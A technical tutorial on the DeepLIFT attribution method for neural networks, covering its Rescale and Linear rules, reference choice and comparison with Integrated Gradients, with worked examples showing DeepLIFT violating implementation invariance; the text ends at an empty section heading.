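# DeepLIFT: how its attributions are computed, where they jump, and which explanation axioms they violate

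## Attributions, activation boundaries and the axioms

DeepLIFT, short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures, is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. The user supplies a trained network, the input whose prediction they want to explain, and a second input, called the reference, as a neutral point of comparison, such as an all-black image. DeepLIFT then gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a letter of a DNA sequence, a number for how much it contributed to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues at Stanford University published a first version in 2016 and a fuller one in 2017.

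The method most similar to DeepLIFT is Integrated Gradients (IG), which three researchers at Google introduced over the same two years. Both methods fix the same faults in an older and simpler technique, and they give the same attributions on simple examples. IG's attributions depend only on the function that the network computes from input to output. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network neuron by neuron, so the internal wiring can also affect its attributions.

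### Networks and activation boundaries

Each neuron in a feed-forward network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z to get its activation, which it passes to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

A very common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with pre-activation z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is on at the input (2, 1), where z and the activation are both 2. It is off at (0.2, 0.3), where z is −0.5 and the activation is 0. The neuron's activation boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where z is exactly zero and the neuron switches between on and off. The ReLU has a kink there,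 so it has no derivative. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts a neuron with z = 0 as on, while *SEEV* (2024), a paper on verifying ReLU networks, labels it "unstable".

A first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line when there are two inputs and a flat hyperplane when there are more. A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's, as *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates with small examples. Together the boundaries divide the input space into a finite number of regions; a toy network with two hidden layers in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* has 11. Inside a region no unit switches, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. The output is continuous across regions, but its gradient (the slopes of the output with respect to each feature) can change abruptly from one region to the next, which causes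 most of the problems with attributions.

### Gradient times input and its two faults

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's contribution to the prediction F(x) relative to a reference input x′. (They call the reference a baseline.)

For a linear model there is an obvious way to get such numbers: multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. If F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the input is (2, 1), the contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to the output, 4. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but it has a gradient at each input, and putting the gradient in their place yields the method known as gradient × input:

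score of feature i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) describe the score as a product of saliency (the feature is present) and sensitivity (the model reacts to it). They also show that these scores sum exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases. The method has no explicit reference, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it implicitly uses a reference of all zeros.

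Real networks have biases, and gradient × input then has two problems. One is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0, the pre-activation is 1 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. At x = 2, the pre-activation is −1, the ReLU is off, and the output is 1. Moving x from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output by 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the change. But the output stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and gradient × input gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

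Switching features off one at a time can also miss features that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a two-input network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). At i₁ = i₂ = 1 the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input alone drops to zero, so each input looks irrelevant when tested separately.

Saturation also occurs in full-sized networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the first paper on IG, the same Google researchers scaled thirty photographs from black to full brightness and recorded a 22-layer image classifier's score for the winning class. The score flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. One photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera", had its largest gradients to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the prediction evidently didn't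 depend on the pixels with the large gradients.

The other fault is thresholding. Shrikumar and colleagues take a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that the output is ReLU(x − 10). Its activation boundary is the point x = 10. Some values on either side:

| x | Pre-activation | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.99 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 |
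| 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

As x increases from 9.99 to 10.01, the output barely changes, but the score of x jumps from 0 to 10.01. The contributions add up to the output only if the bias gets −10, which doesn't help someone asking about the input. A reader who sees a score of 10.01 would conclude that x matters a great deal to a prediction that is practically zero.

### Two answers: DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

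Both faults come from treating the slope at a single point as if it held all the way back to zero. DeepLIFT, described in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), uses finite differences instead of slopes. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, and records each neuron's difference-from-reference, which is its activation on the input minus its activation on the reference. In one of the paper's examples, a ReLU has an activation of 2 on the reference and 0 on the input. The unit is off on the input, so its gradient is zero and gradient-based scores cannot pass through it. But its difference-from-reference is −2, and DeepLIFT sends a share of the change in output back through it, using rules explained in the next section.

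IG keeps the gradient but does not rely on one point. It moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the gradient over the whole line, and multiplies the average by how far each feature has moved. In symbols, with α running from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the input):

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturation example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the reference is 0 and the input is 2. The point a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input is 2α. The slope of F is 1 for the first half of the line, where 2α < 1, and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

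The attribution is also correct in the thresholding example. With reference 0 and input 10.01, the slope is 1 only over the last 0.01, so the average slope is 0.01/10.01 and the attribution is 0.01. At x = 9.99 the attribution is 0, so it does not jump as x crosses 10.

DeepLIFT gives the same answers in both cases because, when there is only one feature, any method whose attributions must sum to the change in output has to give that feature F(x) − F(x′). One-variable examples can expose the faults of gradient × input, but they cannot distinguish DeepLIFT from IG. That takes at least two features and a network where the credit can be divided in more than one way.

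Shrikumar and colleagues accept that IG fixes both faults, but they object partly to the amount of computation it needs. Approximating the integral requires evaluating the gradient at many points on the line, whereas DeepLIFT needs a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

### The axioms

Attributions are hard to judge by experiment. If someone deletes the top-scoring pixels and the prediction does not change as expected, the attribution method may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test that distinguished these cases, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. One can prove that a method satisfies an axiom, or refute the claim with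 a single counterexample. To illustrate all the axioms, suppose an insurer's network outputs a premium of 900 for a customer and 600 for the reference customer.

*Completeness* means that the attributions sum to the output minus the output on the reference. For the insurer's customer, they must sum to 300. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta and build DeepLIFT around it. IG has it because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up slopes along a path gives the total change. Gradient × input lacks it, as both faults above show.

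*Sensitivity(a)* requires that if an input and a reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. For example, if the customer and the reference customer differ only in age, and their premiums differ, then age cannot score zero. Completeness, which is usually said to imply Sensitivity(a), does so only if we also assume that a feature with the same value in both inputs scores zero. Otherwise, a method could satisfy completeness by crediting the wrong feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such properties, lists this assumption separately as missingness. IG meets it automatically because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for such a feature.

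The *dummy axiom*, which the IG paper calls Sensitivity(b), requires that a feature receive zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. If the insurer's network takes the customer's phone number as an input but the premium never varies with it, the phone number must score zero. The axiom concerns only the function the network computes, so this holds even if the phone number enters the network with large weights, as long as their effects always cancel before the output.

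*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks which give the same output on every input receive the same attributions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so a network that computes this expression must get the same attributions as one that passes x straight through. IG satisfies this axiom because equal functions have equal gradients, but DeepLIFT does not always satisfy it.

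Sundararajan and colleagues defend this axiom by arguing that training can settle on different weights for the same function because of chance differences in initialisation, which should not affect the explanation. The strength of this argument depends on what the explanation is for. Montavon and colleagues use "understanding" a model to mean characterising its input–output behaviour rather than its inner workings, and the axiom seems hard to give up for that purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer has less reason to insist on it.

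*Linearity* requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. If the insurer quotes the average of two networks' premiums, and age has an attribution of 100 in one network and 200 in the other, its attribution in the average must be 150.

*Symmetry* applies when swapping two features never changes the output. If the two features also have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they must receive equal attributions. For example, if an insurance premium depends only on the total mileage of a customer's two cars, the cars should receive equal attributions when they have the same mileage and the same reference mileage. The reference condition matters in Sarpong and Commey's example, F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With reference (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. With reference (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to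 x₂. These unequal attributions violate no axiom, because only x₂ differs from its reference value.

The 2017 paper also argued that IG is the only method of its kind to meet all these requirements, but that claim has not held up as stated. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) reviews the counterexamples and proves uniqueness from other combinations of axioms. It also confirms that IG satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance wherever its integral exists.

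### Continuity

*Continuity* matters a good deal for DeepLIFT but is not among the axioms of the IG paper. It means that attributions change by an arbitrarily small amount when the input changes by a small enough amount. For example, two customers whose mileage differs by a metre should get nearly the same explanation. Montavon and colleagues put continuity first among the properties of a good explanation, assuming that the prediction itself is continuous, as it is in any ReLU network. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter version as an axiom, which requires that near any given input, the attributions change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the input. Sarpong and Commey list both versions separately from the classical axioms.

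Gradient × input fails the test at x = 10 in the thresholding example. Montavon and colleagues give a case with two features, F = max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1) the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the scores are 1.01 and 0. At (1, 1.01) the scores are 0 and 1.01. The output is 1.01 at both points, but the entire attribution moves from x₁ to x₂.

IG with reference (0, 0) jumps in the same way. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1) stays on the side where x₁ is larger, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the endpoint and the attributions are again 1.01 and 0. For (1, 1.01) they are again 0 and 1.01. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that IG is undefined at (1, 1) because the whole line runs along the kink. Satisfying every axiom in the 2017 paper therefore does not guarantee continuity.

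Shrikumar and colleagues claim that DeepLIFT avoids the jumps that biases cause in gradient × input, because a neuron's difference-from-reference varies continuously with the input. This is true for the single ReLU with bias −10. With several features, however, DeepLIFT must also divide each neuron's change among its inputs, and that division could jump even where the total change does not.

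## Computing DeepLIFT attributions with the Rescale rule

In a network that consists of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities such as the ReLU, DeepLIFT needs only two rules. The Linear rule divides the change in a weighted sum among its inputs, and the Rescale rule carries a change through a nonlinearity. The whole procedure is:

1. Choose a reference input and the output neuron to explain.
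2. Run the network on the reference and store every pre-activation and activation.
3. Run it on the actual input and store the same numbers.
4. Subtract the reference values from the actual values to get the differences, written Δ.
5. Give each weighted sum and each nonlinearity its multipliers, using the Linear and Rescale rules.
6. Work backwards from the output, combining these into one multiplier for each input feature.
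7. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's difference-from-reference to get its attribution.
8. Check that the attributions sum to the output minus the output on the reference.

A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it, so it works like a slope measured over a finite interval. Every step after step 1 follows fixed rules.

### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference input by asking what they want to measure differences against. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used an image of all zeros because the background pixels are zero. Background pixels then do not differ from the reference, so their attributions are zero and all the attribution goes to the strokes.

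An all-zero input is less meaningful for DNA. Networks usually read a DNA sequence as four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. For the simulated sequences in the 2017 paper, the reference at every position held the background frequency of each letter, which was 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. An A in the sequence therefore differs from the reference by +0.7 in the A channel, −0.3 in the T channel and −0.2 in each of the other two. Shrikumar and colleagues also got sensible results by shuffling each sequence several times, using each shuffled copy as a reference, and averaging the attributions.

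According to kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the method authors' code repository, the reason for shuffling is that a reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones they do. By default, the genomics library tangermeme shuffles a sequence in a way that preserves its pairs of neighbouring letters but breaks up motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* compares 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles on a sequence that contains the same motif twice. With one shuffle, several letters inside a motif score zero because the shuffled copy happens to have the same letter in that place. With more shuffles, the scores for the two copies of the motif become more alike, and each further shuffle changes them less. The library's default is 20 shuffles, according to tangermeme's *deep lift shap*, the documentation page for the function.

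With several references, attributions need to be computed for each one and then averaged, because averaging the references first can give a different result. For a single unit y = ReLU(x) with input 1 and references −1 and 1, the output changes by 1 from the first reference and by 0 from the second, so the average attribution is 0.5. Averaging the references first gives a reference of 0 and an attribution of 1. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), which adapts DeepLIFT to the image classifier VMamba, averages the attributions from four random-noise references.

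The choice of reference is less obvious for photographs. The repository describes a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in which using a blurred copy of the input as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out. A black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the network was also responding to colour. An all-zeros reference can also represent different images, depending on how the data is scaled. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) scaled the MNIST digits from −1 for background to 1 for strokes, so zero is mid-grey. In Kakati and Puhan's scaling, zero is the mean colour.

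Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice of reference. A network cannot run with a feature missing, so some number has to represent its absence, and that number can occur in real data. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output on the reference is near zero, but warn that this is not enough. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change could score zero for "elephant", and if it were used as the reference, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

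Some users use knowledge of their field to choose the reference. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces the vector of zeros with an observed reference and leaves the Rescale rule unchanged. The DeepLIFT paper calls finding the best reference an open problem.

### Choosing the output to explain

Most classifiers end by turning raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. They use a sigmoid function for yes-or-no questions and a softmax function for a choice among several classes. Shrikumar and colleagues compute attributions for the logit because probabilities saturate.

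Their example has a logit y = x₁ + x₂ and a reference of (0, 0), where the sigmoid's output is 0.5, so the probability can rise by at most 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is practically 1, and x₁ gets the whole 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still practically 1, but the two features share the rise and get 0.25 each. The contribution of x₁ to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100 while its attribution for the probability has halved, so comparing scores across inputs would be misleading.

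Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the prediction, but DeepLIFT still assigns it a contribution to each logit. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each logit. If a feature contributes 5, 2 and 2 to three logits, the mean is 3 and the corrected contributions are 2, −1 and −1.

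*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that, without such a correction, adding the same term to every logit of an image classifier can strongly distort heatmaps computed from the logits, even though the probabilities stay exactly the same. The paper mainly concerns gradient-based methods but notes that much of the argument extends to DeepLIFT. Subtracting the mean removes the distortion in this case because the added term contributes equally to every logit and cancels. The corrected attributions then sum to the change in the chosen logit minus the average change over all logits.

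There is also a case for explaining the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that anyone who treats the logits as the intended output should also train the network on target values for the logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) says the choice is unsettled, although most methods use logits. In one of its examples, a logit-based heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights a boxer dog in the same picture. For DeepLIFT, the sigmoid example seems a strong reason to prefer logits, at least for comparisons across inputs, and subtracting the mean addresses much of the objection to them.

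### The Linear and Rescale rules

Consider a neuron whose pre-activation is z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where b is the bias. On the reference the same formula gives z0 = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ⁰, where xᵢ⁰ is the reference activation of input i. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δz = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ

The bias cancels, which is why DeepLIFT never assigns credit to biases. The *Linear rule* gives input i the contribution wᵢΔxᵢ, so the input's multiplier is its weight, wᵢ.

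A nonlinearity y = f(z) has only one input, so completeness leaves no choice: z must get the whole of Δy. The *Rescale rule* therefore sets the multiplier to

m = Δy / Δz = (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0)

For a ReLU the result depends on whether the unit is on or off in each of the two runs:

| On the reference | On the input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| Off | On | z / (z − z0) |
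| On | Off | z0 / (z0 − z) |

In all four cases the multiplier is the fraction of the distance between z0 and z that lies above zero. It can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, whereas the gradient of a ReLU is either 0 or 1.

Under the two rules together, input i contributes Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ/Δz to the change in the neuron's activation, so each input's share is proportional to how far it moved the pre-activation. In the 2016 paper's example where a ReLU drops from 2 on the reference to 0 on the input, the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Shrikumar and colleagues assign one third of this −0.4 to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. When inputs move the pre-activation in opposite directions, one input's share can be negative and another's can exceed 100%.

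The 2017 paper also splits every difference into a positive and a negative part. The Rescale rule gives both parts the same multiplier, so the split matters only for the alternative RevealCancel rule.

### The chain rule for multipliers

Each of the two rules covers one step, so DeepLIFT needs a way to combine steps to get from the output back to the input features. Suppose inputs xᵢ feed hidden neurons yⱼ, which feed a target neuron t. Then C(x→y) = m(x→y)Δx, where C(x→y) is the contribution of x to y and m(x→y) is the multiplier.

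The 2016 paper starts from an assumption about inheritance. If xᵢ accounts for a quarter of the change in a hidden neuron, it inherits a quarter of that neuron's contribution to the target. Adding this up over all the hidden neurons gives

C(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ [C(xᵢ→yⱼ) / Δyⱼ] × C(yⱼ→t)

Replacing C(yⱼ→t) with m(yⱼ→t)Δyⱼ cancels the Δyⱼ:

C(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ C(xᵢ→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→t)

Dividing both sides by Δxᵢ gives the chain rule for multipliers:

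m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→t)

This has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so one backward pass through the network gives the multipliers of all input features.

The rule also preserves completeness. Multiply it by Δxᵢ, sum over the inputs, and swap the order of the two sums:

Σᵢ m(xᵢ→t)Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) [Σᵢ m(xᵢ→yⱼ)Δxᵢ] = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t)Δyⱼ = Δt

The expression in square brackets equals Δyⱼ because the Linear and Rescale rules are complete at each neuron. The last step holds because the hidden neurons' contributions sum to Δt. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to the input. Kakati and Puhan prove the same for networks with branches, provided the calculation sums the multipliers a neuron receives from all the neurons it feeds before moving further back.

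Shrikumar and colleagues define the chain rule for multipliers, whereas the chain rule for derivatives is a theorem. They justify this definition by showing that it is consistent with completeness. Other ways of dividing the credit could also be consistent with completeness, so a correct sum does not show that each feature got the right share.

The proof also requires every operation in the network to satisfy completeness on its own, and multiplication does not when its multipliers are ordinary derivatives. Ancona and colleagues show this with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). Both factors are 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 1 at the input (2, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so both factors get a multiplier of 1. The Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are ½ and 1, and the attributions are 1 × ½ × 2 = 1 and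 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. They sum to 2, twice the actual change. The multiplication rule in the 2016 paper uses the other factor's average over the reference and the input instead, here ½, which gives attributions of ½ and ½. Such products occur in the gates of recurrent networks, but not in the plain ReLU networks considered here.

### A worked example: network f

Sundararajan and colleagues use a small network with two inputs to compare attribution methods:

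f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Each input passes through its own ReLU. The outer unit subtracts 1 and the second activation from the first activation, and applies another ReLU. With reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the two forward runs give:

| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
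| Outer pre-activation | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The backward pass starts at the outer ReLU. Its pre-activation rises by 2 and its output by 1, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of ½. The weights into the outer unit are 1 and −1. By the Linear rule and the chain rule, the multipliers at the two inner activations are therefore ½ and −½. Each inner ReLU changes by exactly as much as its input, so its own multiplier is 1 and the values pass through unchanged. Multiplying by the input differences gives

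- x₁: ½ × 3 = 1.5
- x₂: −½ × 1 = −0.5

The attributions sum to 1, the change in the output. At the same point, the outer unit is on and its slope is 1, so gradient × input gives 3 and −1, which sum to 2.

The negative score means that x₂ lowered the output. One can check both scores by switching the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time. Switching x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and switching x₂ then lowers it to 1. Switching x₂ first leaves the output at 0, and switching x₁ then raises it to 1. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, the same as DeepLIFT.

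Such averages over all orders are called Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of them, but the two sometimes differ. At (1.5, 1), the outer pre-activation is −0.5, so the outer unit stays off, its multiplier is 0, and both DeepLIFT attributions are 0. The Shapley values are 0.25 and −0.25.

### Saturation and thresholding

The same steps fix both faults of gradient × input. An example of saturation is the two-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The ReLU's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = ½, even though the gradient at the input is zero. The weight before the ReLU is −1 for each input and the weight after it is also −1, so each input has a multiplier of (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each input differs from its reference by 1 and therefore gets an attribution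 of ½. The two attributions add up to the output's full increase from 0 to 1.

ReLU(x − 10) with a reference input of 0 is an example of thresholding. The pre-activation at the reference is −10. At x = 9.99 the unit outputs 0, as it does at the reference, so the attribution is 0. At x = 10.01 the pre-activation is 10.01 above its reference value, but the output is only 0.01 above, so the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001. Multiplying this by the input difference of 10.01 gives an attribution of 0.01. At x = 12 the multiplier is 2/12 and the attribution is 2. The attribution rises continuously from zero as x passes 10 because the multiplier also rises from zero.

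### When the pre-activation barely changes

The Rescale rule divides by z − z0. If the two are equal, the multiplier is 0/0, and if they are nearly equal, rounding errors can swamp the result. As z approaches z0, however, the ratio approaches the derivative of the nonlinearity at z0. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore use the gradient in place of the ratio when z is very close to z0. (If z0 is exactly zero, a ReLU has no derivative there, and the software has to pick a value.)

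The multiplier of a neuron that has not changed can still affect the attributions of its inputs, even though the neuron contributes nothing to the total, because those inputs may have changed in ways that cancel. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) has a pre-activation of 1 at both the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The derivative there is 1, so the fallback gives attributions of 1 and −1, while setting the multiplier to 0 would give 0 and 0. Both pairs sum to zero, as completeness requires, so both pass the final check in the procedure.

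Kakati and Puhan confirmed this on a full-sized network by deliberately putting a wrong fallback derivative into their code for the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The attributions still summed correctly. They caught the error by moving the reference very close to the input, where the multipliers should match the ordinary gradient.

### Rescale as backpropagation with a different slope

The resemblance between multipliers and derivatives is exact enough to give a compact formula. One can compute the gradient of a network by taking every path from a feature to the output, multiplying together all the weights and all the slopes f′(z) along the path, and adding up the paths. Proposition 2 of Ancona and colleagues states that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule does the same calculation with each f′(z) replaced by

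g(z) = (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0)

and then multiplies the result for feature i by xᵢ − xᵢ⁰. The proof compares the two calculations piece by piece. The Linear rule's multiplier is the weight, which is also the ordinary derivative of a weighted sum. The Rescale rule's multiplier is g(z) by definition. The chain rules are identical, so the totals must be too. In practice this means that a programmer can reuse the automatic differentiation built into machine-learning software and override only the slope of each nonlinearity.

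DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as gradient × input when a ReLU network has no biases and the reference is all zeros. Then z0 is zero at every unit, so g(z) = ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, just like the gradient.

For a ReLU or any smooth nonlinearity, g(z) is the average slope between z0 and z. Ancona and colleagues use this to relate DeepLIFT to IG. IG averages the gradient of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages. The results can differ because the chain rule does not hold in general for average slopes. They agree for network f at (3, 1) because both inner ReLUs are linear along the whole line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which leaves only the outer nonlinearity to average. The outer pre-activation is 2α − 1, where α is the fraction of the line covered, so the outer unit is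 on for exactly the second half. The average gradients are therefore ½ and −½, and IG gives 1.5 and −0.5, as DeepLIFT does.

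## Testing whether equivalent networks get the same attributions

At (3, 1), DeepLIFT and IG both give attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for network f. To distinguish the methods, Sundararajan and colleagues rewired f into a network g that has the same output on every input. IG's attributions for g are still 1.5 and −0.5, but DeepLIFT's are 2 and −1. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore violates implementation invariance.

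### Network g

The two networks are:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks have two inner ReLUs that feed an outer one, and their weights are the same. The only difference is that f subtracts 1 at the outer unit, while g subtracts it from x₁ before the inner ReLU.

To prove that the outputs are always equal, consider two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are both x₁ − 1. The outer units have the same pre-activation, so they have the same output.
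- If x₁ < 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero. Subtracting ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, cannot make either of them positive, so both outputs are 0.

In the second case, the outer pre-activations differ. At (0, 0), for example, the outer pre-activation is −1 in f and 0 in g. The outer ReLU turns both into 0, so the two networks still have the same outputs.

With reference (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the forward runs through g give:

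| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outer pre-activation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outer unit's output changes by as much as its pre-activation, so its multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU for x₁ has a multiplier of 2/3, and the one for x₂ has a multiplier of 1. The attributions are therefore

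- x₁: 1 × 2/3 × 3 = 2
- x₂: −1 × 1 × 1 = −1

They sum to 1, as completeness requires, and so do the attributions for f.

The disagreement can be much larger than the output. At (12, 10), both networks still output 1, and IG gives 6 and −5 for both. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for f, but 11 and −10 for g.

### Why the attributions differ

IG moves the input in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). A fraction α of the way along, the input is (3α, α), and the outer pre-activations are as follows:

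| α | Input | Outer pre-activation in f | Outer pre-activation in g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | (1, 1/3) | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In f, the outer unit's pre-activation rises steadily from −1 to 1. In g, it first falls from 0 to −1/3, because x₂ already lowers it while x₁ is still below its threshold of 1, and then rises to 1. In both networks the outer unit is on for exactly the second half of the line, so IG multiplies the input differences by average gradients of ½ for x₁ and −½ for x₂.

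DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends of the line. In f these are −1 and 1, and half of that interval lies above zero, so the Rescale multiplier of ½ is correct. In g they are 0 and 1. That whole interval lies above zero, so the multiplier is 1, as if the outer unit had been on along the whole line. The calculation does not account for the dip to −1/3 between the ends.

Correcting the outer unit's slope would not be enough to recover IG's answer. In g, the inner ReLU for x₁ is on for the last two thirds of the line and the outer unit is on for the last half. Multiplying these average slopes gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which makes the attribution for x₁ equal to 1. But the output's slope with respect to x₁ is the product of the two slopes at each point, which is 1 throughout the second half of the line, where both units are on, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is therefore 1/2, and the attribution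 is 1.5. The product of the averages is too small because the inner unit is always on when the outer one is, so the two slopes are not independent. Using it would also break completeness, since the attributions would be 1 and −0.5, which do not sum to the change in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the violation by saying that the chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences. The inequality they print to show this is not quite right. It has a single intermediate quantity h between the input and the output, and in that case the change in h simply cancels:

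(Δf/Δh) × (Δh/Δx) = Δf/Δx

The problem arises when several features change together, because a finite change then has no single slope with respect to one feature. Raising x₁ from 0 to 3 raises the output of f and g by 2 if x₂ is 0, but by 1 if x₂ is 1. DeepLIFT computes a number between or around these from the hidden values, which differ between f and g.

Attributions of 2 and −1 are still defensible. Switching x₁ to its actual value first and x₂ second gives exactly these numbers. So does averaging gradients as IG does, but along a route that goes straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then straight to (3, 1). IG belongs to a family of "path methods", each of which uses a particular route. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that every path method satisfies implementation invariance, since the gradients along a given route depend only on the function. In this example DeepLIFT also gives the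 attributions of a path method, but the route depends on how the network is wired.

Completeness would not settle which pair is right either. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, observe that one number can be divided among several features in infinitely many ways. They try to narrow the choice by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series, a sum of terms that each involve one feature or a group of features. A term that involves two features should be credited only to those two. This restriction is sensible, but it would not help decide between the two pairs here, because x₁ and x₂ are the only features.

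### When Rescale equals Integrated Gradients

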